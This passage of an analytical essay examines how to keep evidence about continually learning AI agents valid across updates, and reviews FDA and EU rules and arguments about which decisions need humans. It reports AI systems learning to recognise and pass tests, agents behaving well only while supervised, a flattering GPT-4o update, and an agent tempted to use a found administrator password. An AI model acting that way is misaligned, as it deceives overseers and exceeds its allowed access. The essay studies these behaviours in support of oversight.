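At most, the full record shows that the average failure rate over those 49 versions was below 0.029%. If the rate rose steadily from zero, the newest version could be failing at twice the average rate. If it jumped at the last update, only the 208 actions since then are direct evidence about the new rate, and they can't rule out a rate of 1.4%.

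A widely used model that takes a million actions a day would reach 10,200 in 15 minutes. But someone has to find out whether each action was right, and this can take much longer than five hours, as it did with the false tip that Philadelphia's police learned about after 81 days. If the system learns separately from each user, the company also can't simply add up the users' records, because they come from different versions of the system.

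### A drift budget

Older evidence still counts if the company knows how much an update can change. If each update adds at most δ to the failure rate, then after *k* updates

p_k ≤ p_0 + kδ

where p_0 is the highest failure rate that the original record allows. Suppose p_0 is 0.01%, δ is 0.005 percentage points, and the limit is 0.029%. The failure rate could be 0.015% after one update, 0.020% after two and 0.025% after three. The fourth could take it to 0.030%, which is over the limit.

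With an update every five hours, the fourth arrives after 20 hours. Showing a failure rate below 0.01% takes 30,000 clean actions, or 30 days at 1,000 a day, so a month's evidence lasts less than a day. For it to last another month, each of the next 144 updates could add no more than 0.00013 percentage points to the failure rate, or about one extra failure in 760,000 actions. Once the updates go over the budget, the old record can no longer show that the agent is below the limit, though the agent may still be safe and the updates may even have made it better.

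Finding δ is the difficult part. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring a system to stay within a measurable distance of the version that passed its tests, and automatically re-evaluating it if it moves too far. It adds that such bounds are not yet fully developed. A small distance between two sets of weights doesn't guarantee a small difference in behaviour, especially for rare mistakes.

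A more direct method is to give the old and new versions the same recorded situations and count how often they act differently. If they differ in one case out of 20,000, the failure rate on those cases can't have risen by more than 0.005 percentage points, even if every changed action is wrong. But few useful updates change behavior so little. Cursor's training of Tab, for example, cut the number of suggestions by 21%.

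Comparing the old and new versions' actions in recorded situations can save a lot of work, because people need to check only the actions that changed. If an update changes 2% of 10,200 recorded actions, that leaves 204 to check. However, the recordings all come from the old version, and a new version that starts a job differently may get into situations they don't contain.

A company could instead estimate δ from how much earlier updates changed the agent, but it would have to assume that later updates will change it by similar amounts. Pacchiardi and colleagues, who worry that small differences may grow quickly, suggest "gated adaptation", which limits a system's accumulated experience to an amount whose effects people can reliably forecast. This is in effect a drift budget that pauses adaptation when the limit is reached, and its reliability depends on how accurate the forecasts are.

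### Freezing, testing and rolling back

The simplest way to keep a record valid is to freeze the agent for work where mistakes do serious damage. One copy could learn from everyday jobs while a frozen copy handles payments and deletions. If the frozen copy takes 1,000 actions a day, building a record of 10,200 reviewed actions takes about ten days. If the company replaces that copy every 90 days, it can then work without review for about 80 days. If the record has to cover 75,000 actions, only 15 days are left.

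Freezing has drawbacks. The frozen copy keeps its faults until the next release, and the learning copy gets no practice at the work where mistakes matter most. The company has to freeze the agent's notes as well as its weights.

Another option is to test every update, as Jackson and colleagues do with Composer. This works well for faults that software can detect. Testing 10,200 cases for each update would mean about 49,000 a day, which may be practical if software can mark the answers, but not if people have to.

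A 95% confidence level for each update also gives much less protection over a month. An update exactly at the failure limit has a 5% chance of passing a test of 10,200 cases. If all 144 updates in a month were that bad, about seven would pass. To keep the chance of letting any of them through below 5%, the company would need about 27,000 failure-free cases per update.

Another problem with repeated testing is that the system can learn to pass the tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes two ways this could happen. If the system learns from its conversations with testers, it may learn what they want to see. It may also learn that formal questions and systematic probing usually mean a test, and become more careful only when it encounters them.

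Even if the company keeps test conversations out of the training data and makes the tests look like ordinary work, its staff can still fit the system to the test. If they repeatedly adjust and retest a model whose failure rate is right at the limit, it has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts, even with new cases each time. Reusing cases raises that chance, because the staff learn which ones the model gets wrong.

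A limited release gives an update to a few users first. Suppose a system takes a million actions a day and an update raises its failure rate from 0.01% to 1%. If everyone gets the update, there are 10,000 failures a day. If 1% of users get it, there are 100 among those users. Even if people notice only 13.6% of these, they will see about 14 on the first day, compared with about one a week before the update.

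Small changes are much harder to spot. If the failure rate rises from 0.01% to 0.03%, the trial group has three failures a day instead of one, and people notice a failure only every two or three days. A limited release also can't catch a fault that users like, which is why the trial didn't stop the release of GPT-4o's flattering update.

If something goes wrong, the company can roll back to an earlier checkpoint. This restores the weights, but it doesn't bring back deleted files or recall emails, and any notes that the faulty version wrote remain in memory. The company should return to the last version that passed a full test, which may be much older than the latest update if the fault built up gradually.

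The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also proposes keeping detailed logs of what the system learned, which would help the company find that version. Without them, it is hard to tell whether a failure came from the original training, something the system learned in use, or both.

### Limiting what can change

A company can also let the agent learn only through notes that people can read. Unlike with a change to the weights, the system can record which actions used a note. If the agent retrieves a new note in 2% of its actions, its old record still applies to the other 98%, provided those actions don't depend on earlier ones that used the note. A person could review the 2% until the agent has built up a record of actions that use the note.

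Reading a note isn't enough to tell whether it is safe. Zhao and colleagues found that sensible advice from ordinary tasks made their agents less safe. Notes can also affect each other. If an agent has 1,000 notes and retrieves three at a time, there are about 166 million possible combinations, which is too many to test.

A more ambitious proposal is to separate the parts of a system that hold its safety behaviour from the parts that learn. Doing this within a single neural network is still a research problem. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that training stores a model's refusals in the same weights as everything else, with nothing to protect them from later updates.

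The fixed part is easier to put outside the model, for example in software that blocks payments to unknown accounts. The evidence for such a rule stays valid after any update to the agent, as long as the agent can't change the rule. But a fixed rule covers only what its designers thought of. If the fixed part is another model that judges the agent's actions, its test results may go out of date when the agent changes, even if the judging model stays the same. It may miss new kinds of failure and, as Pacchiardi and colleagues note, raise alarms about things the agent has since learned to do properly.

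### Autonomy that falls back after an update

A company can review everything an agent does at first and then only a random sample once it has a record, just as employers usually give new employees more freedom as they gain experience. If the agent gets an update, the company goes back to reviewing everything until the agent has a new record.

The freedom this gives the agent depends on how often the agent changes. The table shows the share of actions under full review if the record starts from zero after every update. It assumes 1,000 actions a day, a cost of $2 per review and no failures.

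| Harm of a mistake | Clean reviewed actions needed | Update every five hours | Weekly update | Update every 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 75 | 36% | 1% | 0.1% |
| $500 | 750 | 100% | 11% | 0.8% |
| $5,000 | 7,500 | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| $50,000 | 75,000 | 100% | 100% | 83% |

If the agent is updated every five hours, it can gather enough evidence to act with less review when mistakes cost little, but never when a mistake costs $500. A company that wants an agent to make expensive decisions alone therefore has a strong reason to update it less often. The most cautious rule is to discard the agent's record after each update, but a company that can limit how much an update changes the agent's behavior could keep part of that record.

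Falling back has practical problems too. The people who have to start reviewing again may be out of practice or have moved to other work. Staff will be tempted to call an update minor to avoid a review. A company that uses someone else's model may not know about an update, so it would need a contract that requires the supplier to announce each one.

An agent that keeps learning could also come to behave well only during the review period, as some of Langlois and Everitt's agents did during their supervisor's check. Random checks therefore have to continue after the review period ends, and the agent shouldn't be able to tell which actions someone will check.

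With current methods, live learning makes most sense where mistakes do little harm and people notice them quickly. For work where one mistake could cost $50,000, it is safer to freeze both the weights and the notes and to enforce fixed limits from outside the agent.

### Change plans for medical devices

Regulators of medical devices have worked on this problem for longer than most. In the United States, a significant change to a device normally requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which would make frequent updates to AI software impractical. A law passed in December 2022 allows a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

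FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts for such a plan:

1. a description of each planned change
2. a protocol for making and testing the changes, with pass marks fixed in advance
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks

The FDA recommends that a manufacturer's plan for changing a device contain a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These changes must keep the device within its intended use. A change outside the plan will probably need a new application, and so will most changes to the plan.

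Plans can cover software that updates itself automatically, which the guidance also calls continuous learning. The FDA says it will consider such plans, though they add complexity, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far automatic updates can go. It also asks how often updates will happen, whether every device will get the same ones, and whether there is a plan for rolling them back. Manufacturers that want to reuse test data have to explain how they will avoid learning too much about it.

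In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software warns hospital staff when a patient is becoming unstable, and the manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The new version must still detect nearly as many real emergencies as the *original* device, within a margin fixed in advance.

This rule catches slow drift. If each update were compared only with the previous version, with a margin of two percentage points, a device that detects 95% of emergencies could lose 1.9 points in each of ten updates, pass every time and end up detecting 76%. The law has a similar safeguard. A manufacturer that seeks clearance by showing that its new device is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the version from before any changes made under a plan.

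In another version of the example, retraining unexpectedly lets the software predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would need a new application to advertise this, even though it is an improvement, because the plan has no method for testing it.

The guidance is final, and the FDA reissued it in August 2025. It is not binding, although the law behind it is. Other countries are moving in the same direction. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, published in August 2026 by IMDRF, a forum of medical device regulators, recommends "focused and bounded" changes, tests of the changes both individually and together where applicable, and a mechanism that blocks any change that fails. The document creates no legal duties, and some countries may not accept such plans.

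These plans suit a device with one job and a clear measure of success much better than they suit a general-purpose agent. Cursor could state in advance how often it will update Composer and which tests each version must pass, but it couldn't list the changes in behaviour, because those depend on what users reward that day.

The FDA is considering the harder case of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a discussion paper that the agency released in August 2026. Under the discussion paper's approach, a device's risk would depend on how independently it acts and how serious an error would be. The approach also draws on how doctors qualify, through tests, supervised practice and regular reassessment, which closely resembles autonomy in stages. After a device is released, its manufacturer might repeat the tests at intervals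 and have clinicians check a sample of the outputs.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz is sceptical, because the agency has suggested this trade for other devices but been reluctant to make it in practice. The paper asks 26 questions and is not guidance. By November it had drawn more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way, so nobody has tested these ideas on a real product.

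### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending, education and medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment. But for systems that keep learning after release, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation.

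A lender could use this exception for a credit model retrained monthly on new repayment data if the lender had documented the retraining and its expected effect on performance. If the model started using applicants' social media posts and the lender hadn't documented this, the exception wouldn't cover the change. The article doesn't specify how precise the description must be or whether the provider must compare each version with the original. A vague plan could therefore let the model drift far from the original, unless regulators or technical standards call for the kind of detail the FDA does.

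Article 15(4) covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate the risk of such loops or reduce it as far as possible, and take suitable measures against any that remain. Suppose a hiring tool ranks applicants from one university too low. Recruiters then interview few of them, so the tool gets little evidence that it was wrong. The employer could break the loop by interviewing some applicants at random, whatever their rank.

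It is less clear whether flattery that earns approval, and so produces more flattery, counts as a "biased output". The question may rarely arise, because general chatbots and coding assistants are not usually high-risk systems under the Act. Article 15(4) would probably not have covered GPT-4o's flattering update or Composer's needless questions. Neither article sets a maximum failure rate or a minimum number of tests.

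Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Whether the two articles bind a lender or an employer in December 2026 depends on whether the postponement became law before 2 August 2026. For medical devices, the duties have not begun under either timetable.

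## Limits that do not depend on the error rate

Suppose a court uses an AI system to decide which defendants to hold in jail until trial, and researchers have proved that it makes fewer mistakes than any judge. It gets one decision in 1,000 wrong. A judge who reviewed its decisions would catch half of those mistakes but would also wrongly overturn 2% of the correct decisions. In 100,000 cases, the system alone would make 100 mistakes. A judge's review would leave 50 of them and add about 2,000 more. Under the cost-based threshold for review, the court should let the system decide alone.

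Many people would want a judge to decide a case even if an AI system were at least as accurate. They might argue that someone has to answer for the decision, that a defendant is owed a human decision, or that judges would lose their skill if they stopped deciding cases. They might also worry about disasters, or ask who gave the system authority over anyone.

Even in this example, people themselves have to decide what a mistake is before researchers can count any. Researchers can check whether a released defendant came back for trial, but they cannot test whether it is right to jail someone who has a 30% chance of not coming back. That depends on how much freedom we are willing to take from people who would have come back in order to prevent one escape.

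### Someone must be answerable

The argument from responsibility has three premises:

1. When a decision seriously harms someone, it must be possible to hold a person responsible for it.
2. It is fair to hold a person responsible only if they could have foreseen and influenced what happened.
3. When a system decides alone, nobody could have foreseen and influenced the particular decision.

If all three premises are true, a system shouldn't make seriously harmful decisions alone. The philosopher Andreas Matthias defended the third premise in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which is about machines that learn during use. Their behaviour comes partly from experience their makers never saw, so neither maker nor operator can fully predict it. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007), on the grounds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death.

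The second premise is weak because the law often holds people liable for harm they couldn't have predicted in detail. Someone who keeps a tiger is liable for whatever it does if it escapes, because they chose to keep it. A company that releases an AI system has likewise chosen to accept some mistakes, even if it can't say which ones.

Defenders of the argument can reply that liability compensates victims but doesn't give them an explanation. A defendant can ask a judge for reasons and appeal against them, but when hundreds of engineers and millions of users have shaped a system, each can blame the others. A court can solve much of this problem by naming an official who answers for the system and must explain its decisions. The argument therefore requires someone to accept responsibility before the system acts, and again whenever it changes, but it probably doesn't require a person to make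 every decision. A company that chose to train a system on users' reactions can't excuse the system's behavior by saying that users taught it.

Another proposal is to make the AI system a legal person, which victims could sue. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI scientists, Pope Leo XIV (2026) warned that this could hide human responsibility and leave victims dealing with a faceless entity. A system also has only the money people give it, so its owner could use it to limit what victims can claim.

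### When people are owed a human decision

Some decisions, such as jailing someone, taking away their child or killing them, treat a person as an object of judgment. According to the argument from dignity, the person is owed a decision by someone who understands what these things mean for a human life. An AI system can process facts about the person, but it doesn't understand jail or death in this way, so it can't give them what they are owed, even when its decision is correct. In August 2026, the head of the United Nations and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross made a similar claim when they called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line" (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*).

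Human decisions often fall short of this ideal. A tired judge with forty cases may barely look at the defendant, and a pilot may bomb a building knowing nothing about the people inside. The legal scholar Aziz Huq argued in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would serve people better than a right to a human one. That is surely true for an innocent defendant whom the judge would jail and the system would release.

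But the court could let the system decide and give each defendant the right to ask for a judge. The judge would add 2,000 mistakes by deciding every case, but only about 100 if 5% of defendants ask. Some of those 100 would harm other people, such as a witness whom a released defendant threatens, but it still seems reasonable to accept them so that defendants can get a hearing. This solution doesn't work for decisions to kill, because the person can't ask for a human decision afterwards.

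### Keeping the ability to take over

Even an excellent system can go down, come under attack or get a bad update. People can take over only if they still know how to do the work, and they lose that skill without practice. Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how automation removes the routine work that keeps operators skilled, then leaves them the hardest cases when it fails.

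We don't usually keep people working just to preserve a skill, though. Few sailors can navigate by the stars, and pilots practise emergencies in simulators. Simulators suit flying because a pilot finds out at once whether the landing worked. A judge gets no such feedback from a made-up case, so judges may need to practise on some real ones.

Suppose the court wants to keep 20 judges ready, and each needs 100 real cases a year. The judges would decide 2,000 of the 100,000 cases. If they get 2% of these wrong, they will make 40 mistakes where the system would have made two. The 38 extra mistakes are few, but each would affect someone, and the court would have to explain to 2,000 defendants why their cases went to the less accurate decision-maker.

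People need power as well as skill to take over from an AI. A judge who remembers how to decide bail can't do so if the court has sold its records system to the company that runs the AI, or if the law no longer recognises the judge's order. The argument is therefore a reason to limit how much a society hands over to AI at once, but it doesn't identify any particular decision that a person must make.

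### Errors that leave no second chance

People usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it. They can't do this for an error such as starting a nuclear war. They also can't rely on a track record to establish a low enough error rate, because showing that a system starts a war by mistake less than once in a million alerts would take three million real alerts without a mistake. Since neither experience nor testing can justify trusting the system, it shouldn't make such decisions alone.

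This argument doesn't quite fit the thought experiment, which assumes that someone has proved the error rate. If the proof were sound, the argument would fail. It has force because nobody could get such a proof for a catastrophe.

The argument counts equally against people, since no president has a record of three million alerts. But a launch could require both a person and a system to agree. If each would wrongly launch missiles with probability 1 in 10,000 in a given year, and their mistakes are independent, requiring both to agree cuts the risk to 1 in 100 million. Shared causes of error, such as a false radar image that both rely on, would make the real benefit smaller.

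Requiring the person and the system to agree also makes it more likely that a needed action isn't taken. Failing to launch a missile is a better mistake than launching one wrongly, but failing to shut down an overheating reactor is worse than shutting one down unnecessarily, so either the person or the system should be able to shut it down alone. The argument from catastrophe therefore supports a human veto over actions that could cause a disaster, but not over actions that prevent one.

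### Authority needs consent

However accurate an AI system is, accuracy alone doesn't give it authority over anyone. The same is true of a person who makes better decisions than others. An economist who knows the best tax rate, for example, has no right to impose it. In a democracy, authority comes from the consent of the people under it, usually given through laws and elections, and they can withdraw it.

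However, people could consent to being governed partly by an AI system. A parliament could give it the power to set bail, much as parliaments have let central banks set interest rates. If a law can authorise a court to use the system, the argument from consent no longer rules it out.

The reply is that consent counts only if people know roughly what they are agreeing to and can change their minds. A job applicant who has to click "I agree" to be considered at all has hardly consented. People who consent to a system that keeps learning are also consenting to something that may soon behave differently. A parliament can accept this if it sets limits that the system can't change, as it does when it writes a central bank's mandate. Under this argument, a system may make decisions for people but may not decide how much authority it has.

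### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue for a general limit. They rank agents by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls:

| Type of agent | What the model controls | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Only its own output | Everything the program does |
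| Router | Which of two or more paths the program takes | How each path works |
| Tool call | How to use a function, including the inputs | Which functions the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when, how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writing and running new code | Nothing, according to the ranking |

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed agent products and research, and considered how each level of autonomy affects 14 values, such as privacy, efficiency and safety. Several benefits grow with autonomy, including how much an agent can help, but so do many of the risks. Steps that each look safe can be harmful together.

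Their best argument for drawing the line at the last level is that an agent that writes its own code can create security breaches its developers didn't foresee. At the first four levels, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and that developers should build semi-autonomous agents instead. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes a similar position.

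Supporters of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, say it could help with hunger and climate change, and some think it would have to be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even then, people should keep some control.

The paper is inconsistent about which agents count as fully autonomous. Its text defines them as agents that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but its ranking includes any agent that writes and runs new code. Claude Code running in a sandbox, with a user approving every command, is fully autonomous under the ranking but not under the definition, because the sandbox is a constraint. The definition is much easier to defend, since the ranking would rule out tools that programmers use every day.

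The claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit is also hard to reconcile with the finding that agents become more helpful at every level of autonomy. The review identifies kinds of risk but doesn't measure their size, so it can't show that the harms outweigh the benefits.

Mitchell and colleagues end with a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared the different warning systems and found the error. This is good evidence for checks on unreliable computers, but by itself it is an argument about error rates, so a more reliable computer would weaken it. It supports a lasting limit only when combined with the argument that nobody can prove such a computer is reliable enough.

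The philosopher Erich Riesen argued in *The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) that weapons that reliably obeyed the laws of war could spare soldiers the psychological and moral damage of killing. Anyone who wants a permanent ban has to explain why human control is worth that damage. The argument from dignity is an attempt to do so, and people who reject it will probably find it hard to justify a ban on weapons that reliable.

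### When required oversight protects the system

Suppose a government agency accepts that it owes people a human decision and orders a clerk to sign off on every result from its fraud-detection system. The clerk has 400 cases in a seven-hour day, or 63 seconds each. The agency can now tell the public that people make the decisions, and the vendor can say that its software only gives advice, but the families whom the system wrongly accuses are no better off.

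*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 such policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. The measured weakness of reviewers gives good reason to doubt this. The policies therefore create a false sense of security. Agencies can adopt faulty or controversial systems without fixing them, and both agencies and vendors can avoid accountability.

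Green wants institutions to oversee the use of algorithms. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that any planned human oversight works, and submit both to public review. For the fraud system, this would mean testing whether clerks catch false accusations in 63 seconds. If they don't, the agency could hire more clerks or drop the system.

A clerk like this may also take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. They protect the technology by absorbing responsibility for an action they barely controlled. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the example of airline pilots, who are legally responsible for the flight even though software controls nearly all of it.

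*Moral crumple zones*, a newspaper column on Elish's work, applies the idea to the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation. The driver bore some blame, since investigators found that a television programme had been streaming on the driver's phone. But Uber had designed the job, which was to watch a car drive itself for hours, and had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was in control.

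Elish's argument is a serious problem for anyone who defends human oversight on grounds of responsibility. A victim can blame a nominal overseer, but that overseer could not have prevented the harm. If a person had no realistic chance of stopping a decision, whoever set up the arrangement is responsible. Green's argument shows that a law can't create a human decision by requiring a signature, but it doesn't show that human decisions are worthless. Where a person is owed a human decision and the agency can't provide a proper one, the agency shouldn't use the system for that decision.

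### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse its decisions, stop it, and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. The oversight measures have to suit the system's risk and autonomy, so the article doesn't require a person to approve each decision. It also sets no minimum share of mistakes that overseers must catch, which leaves it open to Green's criticism.

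The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate checks catch more false matches. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. Out of 1,000 false matches, one checker lets through 300, and two independent checkers let through 90. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and always agrees, 300 still get through. EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in police, border and asylum work, where a false match can do the most harm.

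The human oversight duty in Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't bind anyone yet, because the postponement that the European Commission proposed in 2025 has become law. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and in August 2028 for the other high-risk systems. The content of the oversight duty hasn't changed. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) complains that the EU merely bought time and left the Act's excessive demands in place. One firm limit has applied since February 2025, when the Act's list of banned practices took effect. Police may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on a live biometric match, however accurate the system is.

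Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, comes closest to a general right to a human decision. Since 2018, it has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

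European regulators say that a company can't avoid Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, by adding a token human check. In 2023 the EU's highest court also ruled that a credit agency's automatic score is itself a decision if the bank relies heavily on it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording the article so that a company could use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision instead.

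### Weapons and the dispute over Claude

The US Defense Department's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires that these weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A commander could exercise judgment by choosing where and when to switch on a weapon that then picks its own targets. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use. If a weapon's behaviour changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again.

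According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

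Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons depends on the error rate, but its objection to mass surveillance does not. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day prove critical for national defence. That objection would disappear if the models became good enough. The objection to mass surveillance would remain, because a more accurate model would make the surveillance more intrusive.

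Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court's majority accepted a security argument about Anthropic's ability to influence its models. A federal court in California had ruled in August that a parallel label, under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. The case shows a conflict over who may set limits such as requiring a person to make any decision to kill. It doesn't settle whether a person must make that decision, because the case was about the government's powers over suppliers. Voters have some control over a government and almost none over a company, so the argument from consent favours the Pentagon, but it doesn't oblige a company to supply whatever a government asks for.

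### Microsoft's code and the Pope's address

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), a Reuters report, says that a model must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must count any violation of the code as a failure. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) adds that the code ranks human control above finishing a task. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the draft is 37 pages long and that Microsoft intends it to guide models from 2027.

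Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database when its access expires. It finds an administrator's password in an old file and could use it to finish the job. Under Microsoft's ranking, the agent should stop and report that it failed, even if the administrator would almost certainly have agreed. An agent trained mainly to complete tasks would tend to use the password. The draft hasn't yet been used in training a model, so nobody knows how well Microsoft's models will follow it.

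A duty to accept shutdown doesn't settle which decisions belong to people. A model could decide thousands of bail cases and still switch off whenever someone asked. Leo XIV's address concerns which decisions people may hand over. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* quotes the English version, in which the third of five points is that "certain decisions must never be delegated". The examples are placing a person on a target list and entering them in a border control database, both of which risk reducing the person to a data point.

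But the Pope then asks that decisions about life, freedom and force remain subject to "effective, informed and responsible human oversight", which is a weaker demand. An officer who watches a weapon choose its targets, and has time to stop it, might provide effective oversight even though the military has delegated the decision to the weapon. The Pope clearly wants the stronger limit for weapons, and urged the governments due to meet in Geneva in November to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The weaker demand is more practical for border databases, where software already sorts millions of people, though a clerk with 63 seconds per case wouldn't meet it.

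Microsoft's limit and the Pope's are compatible, and each addresses a problem that the other leaves open. A rule about which decisions people must make is of little use if the system resists those decisions, and a system that always obeys can still carry out a decision that nobody thought about.

### May a system rewrite its own rules?

A person who gives an agent permission to act also sets its limits. If the agent can change those limits by learning from feedback, its authority no longer comes from that person's decision.

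This can happen if, for convenience, an agent stops asking about a type of command once its user has approved it five times in a row. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. At that rate, a dangerous type of command has a 48% chance (0.864⁵) of getting permanent permission after its first five requests. The real chance would probably be higher, because some users approve everything. The user consented to five individual commands, but the agent would treat this as consent to all future commands of that type. If the user writes the same rule by hand, it may be just as unwise, but the user has at least chosen it.

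Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, would go much further. According to Briefly's *Microsoft's superintelligence plan puts people first*, he believes very advanced AI must not have total autonomy, the capacity to improve itself or the ability to set its own goals. Banning all self-improvement in the agents of 2026 would give up real benefits. The safeguards in *SafeCoEvo* improved by revising their own rules, although they relied on safety labels that ordinary users don't supply.

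It makes sense to let an agent decide by itself to ask about more actions, but to require a person's permission before it asks about fewer. The arguments from responsibility and consent both support this, since somebody with authority would have approved every increase in the agent's freedom. The agent could still suggest a looser rule and give its evidence.

Stricter rules have drawbacks too. If an agent put 1% of its remaining unsupervised actions under review each week, people would be reviewing 41% of the originally unsupervised actions after a year, and tired reviewers would miss more mistakes. Someone would have to remove unnecessary rules regularly. Stricter rules should also make the agent ask a person more often, not simply do less, since doing nothing can be more dangerous than acting.

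Developers can enforce this arrangement only for rules outside the model, such as permissions in a settings file that the agent can't edit. So when the case for a human limit on a decision is strong, that limit shouldn't exist only in the weights of a model that keeps learning.

The definition of a mistake also needs this protection. If the court's system learned from defendants' complaints, it might come to count a decision as an error only when someone complained about it. Defendants it wrongly released would seldom complain. The system's measured error rate could fall while its decisions got worse, and the court would be relying on that rate to justify letting it act without human review.
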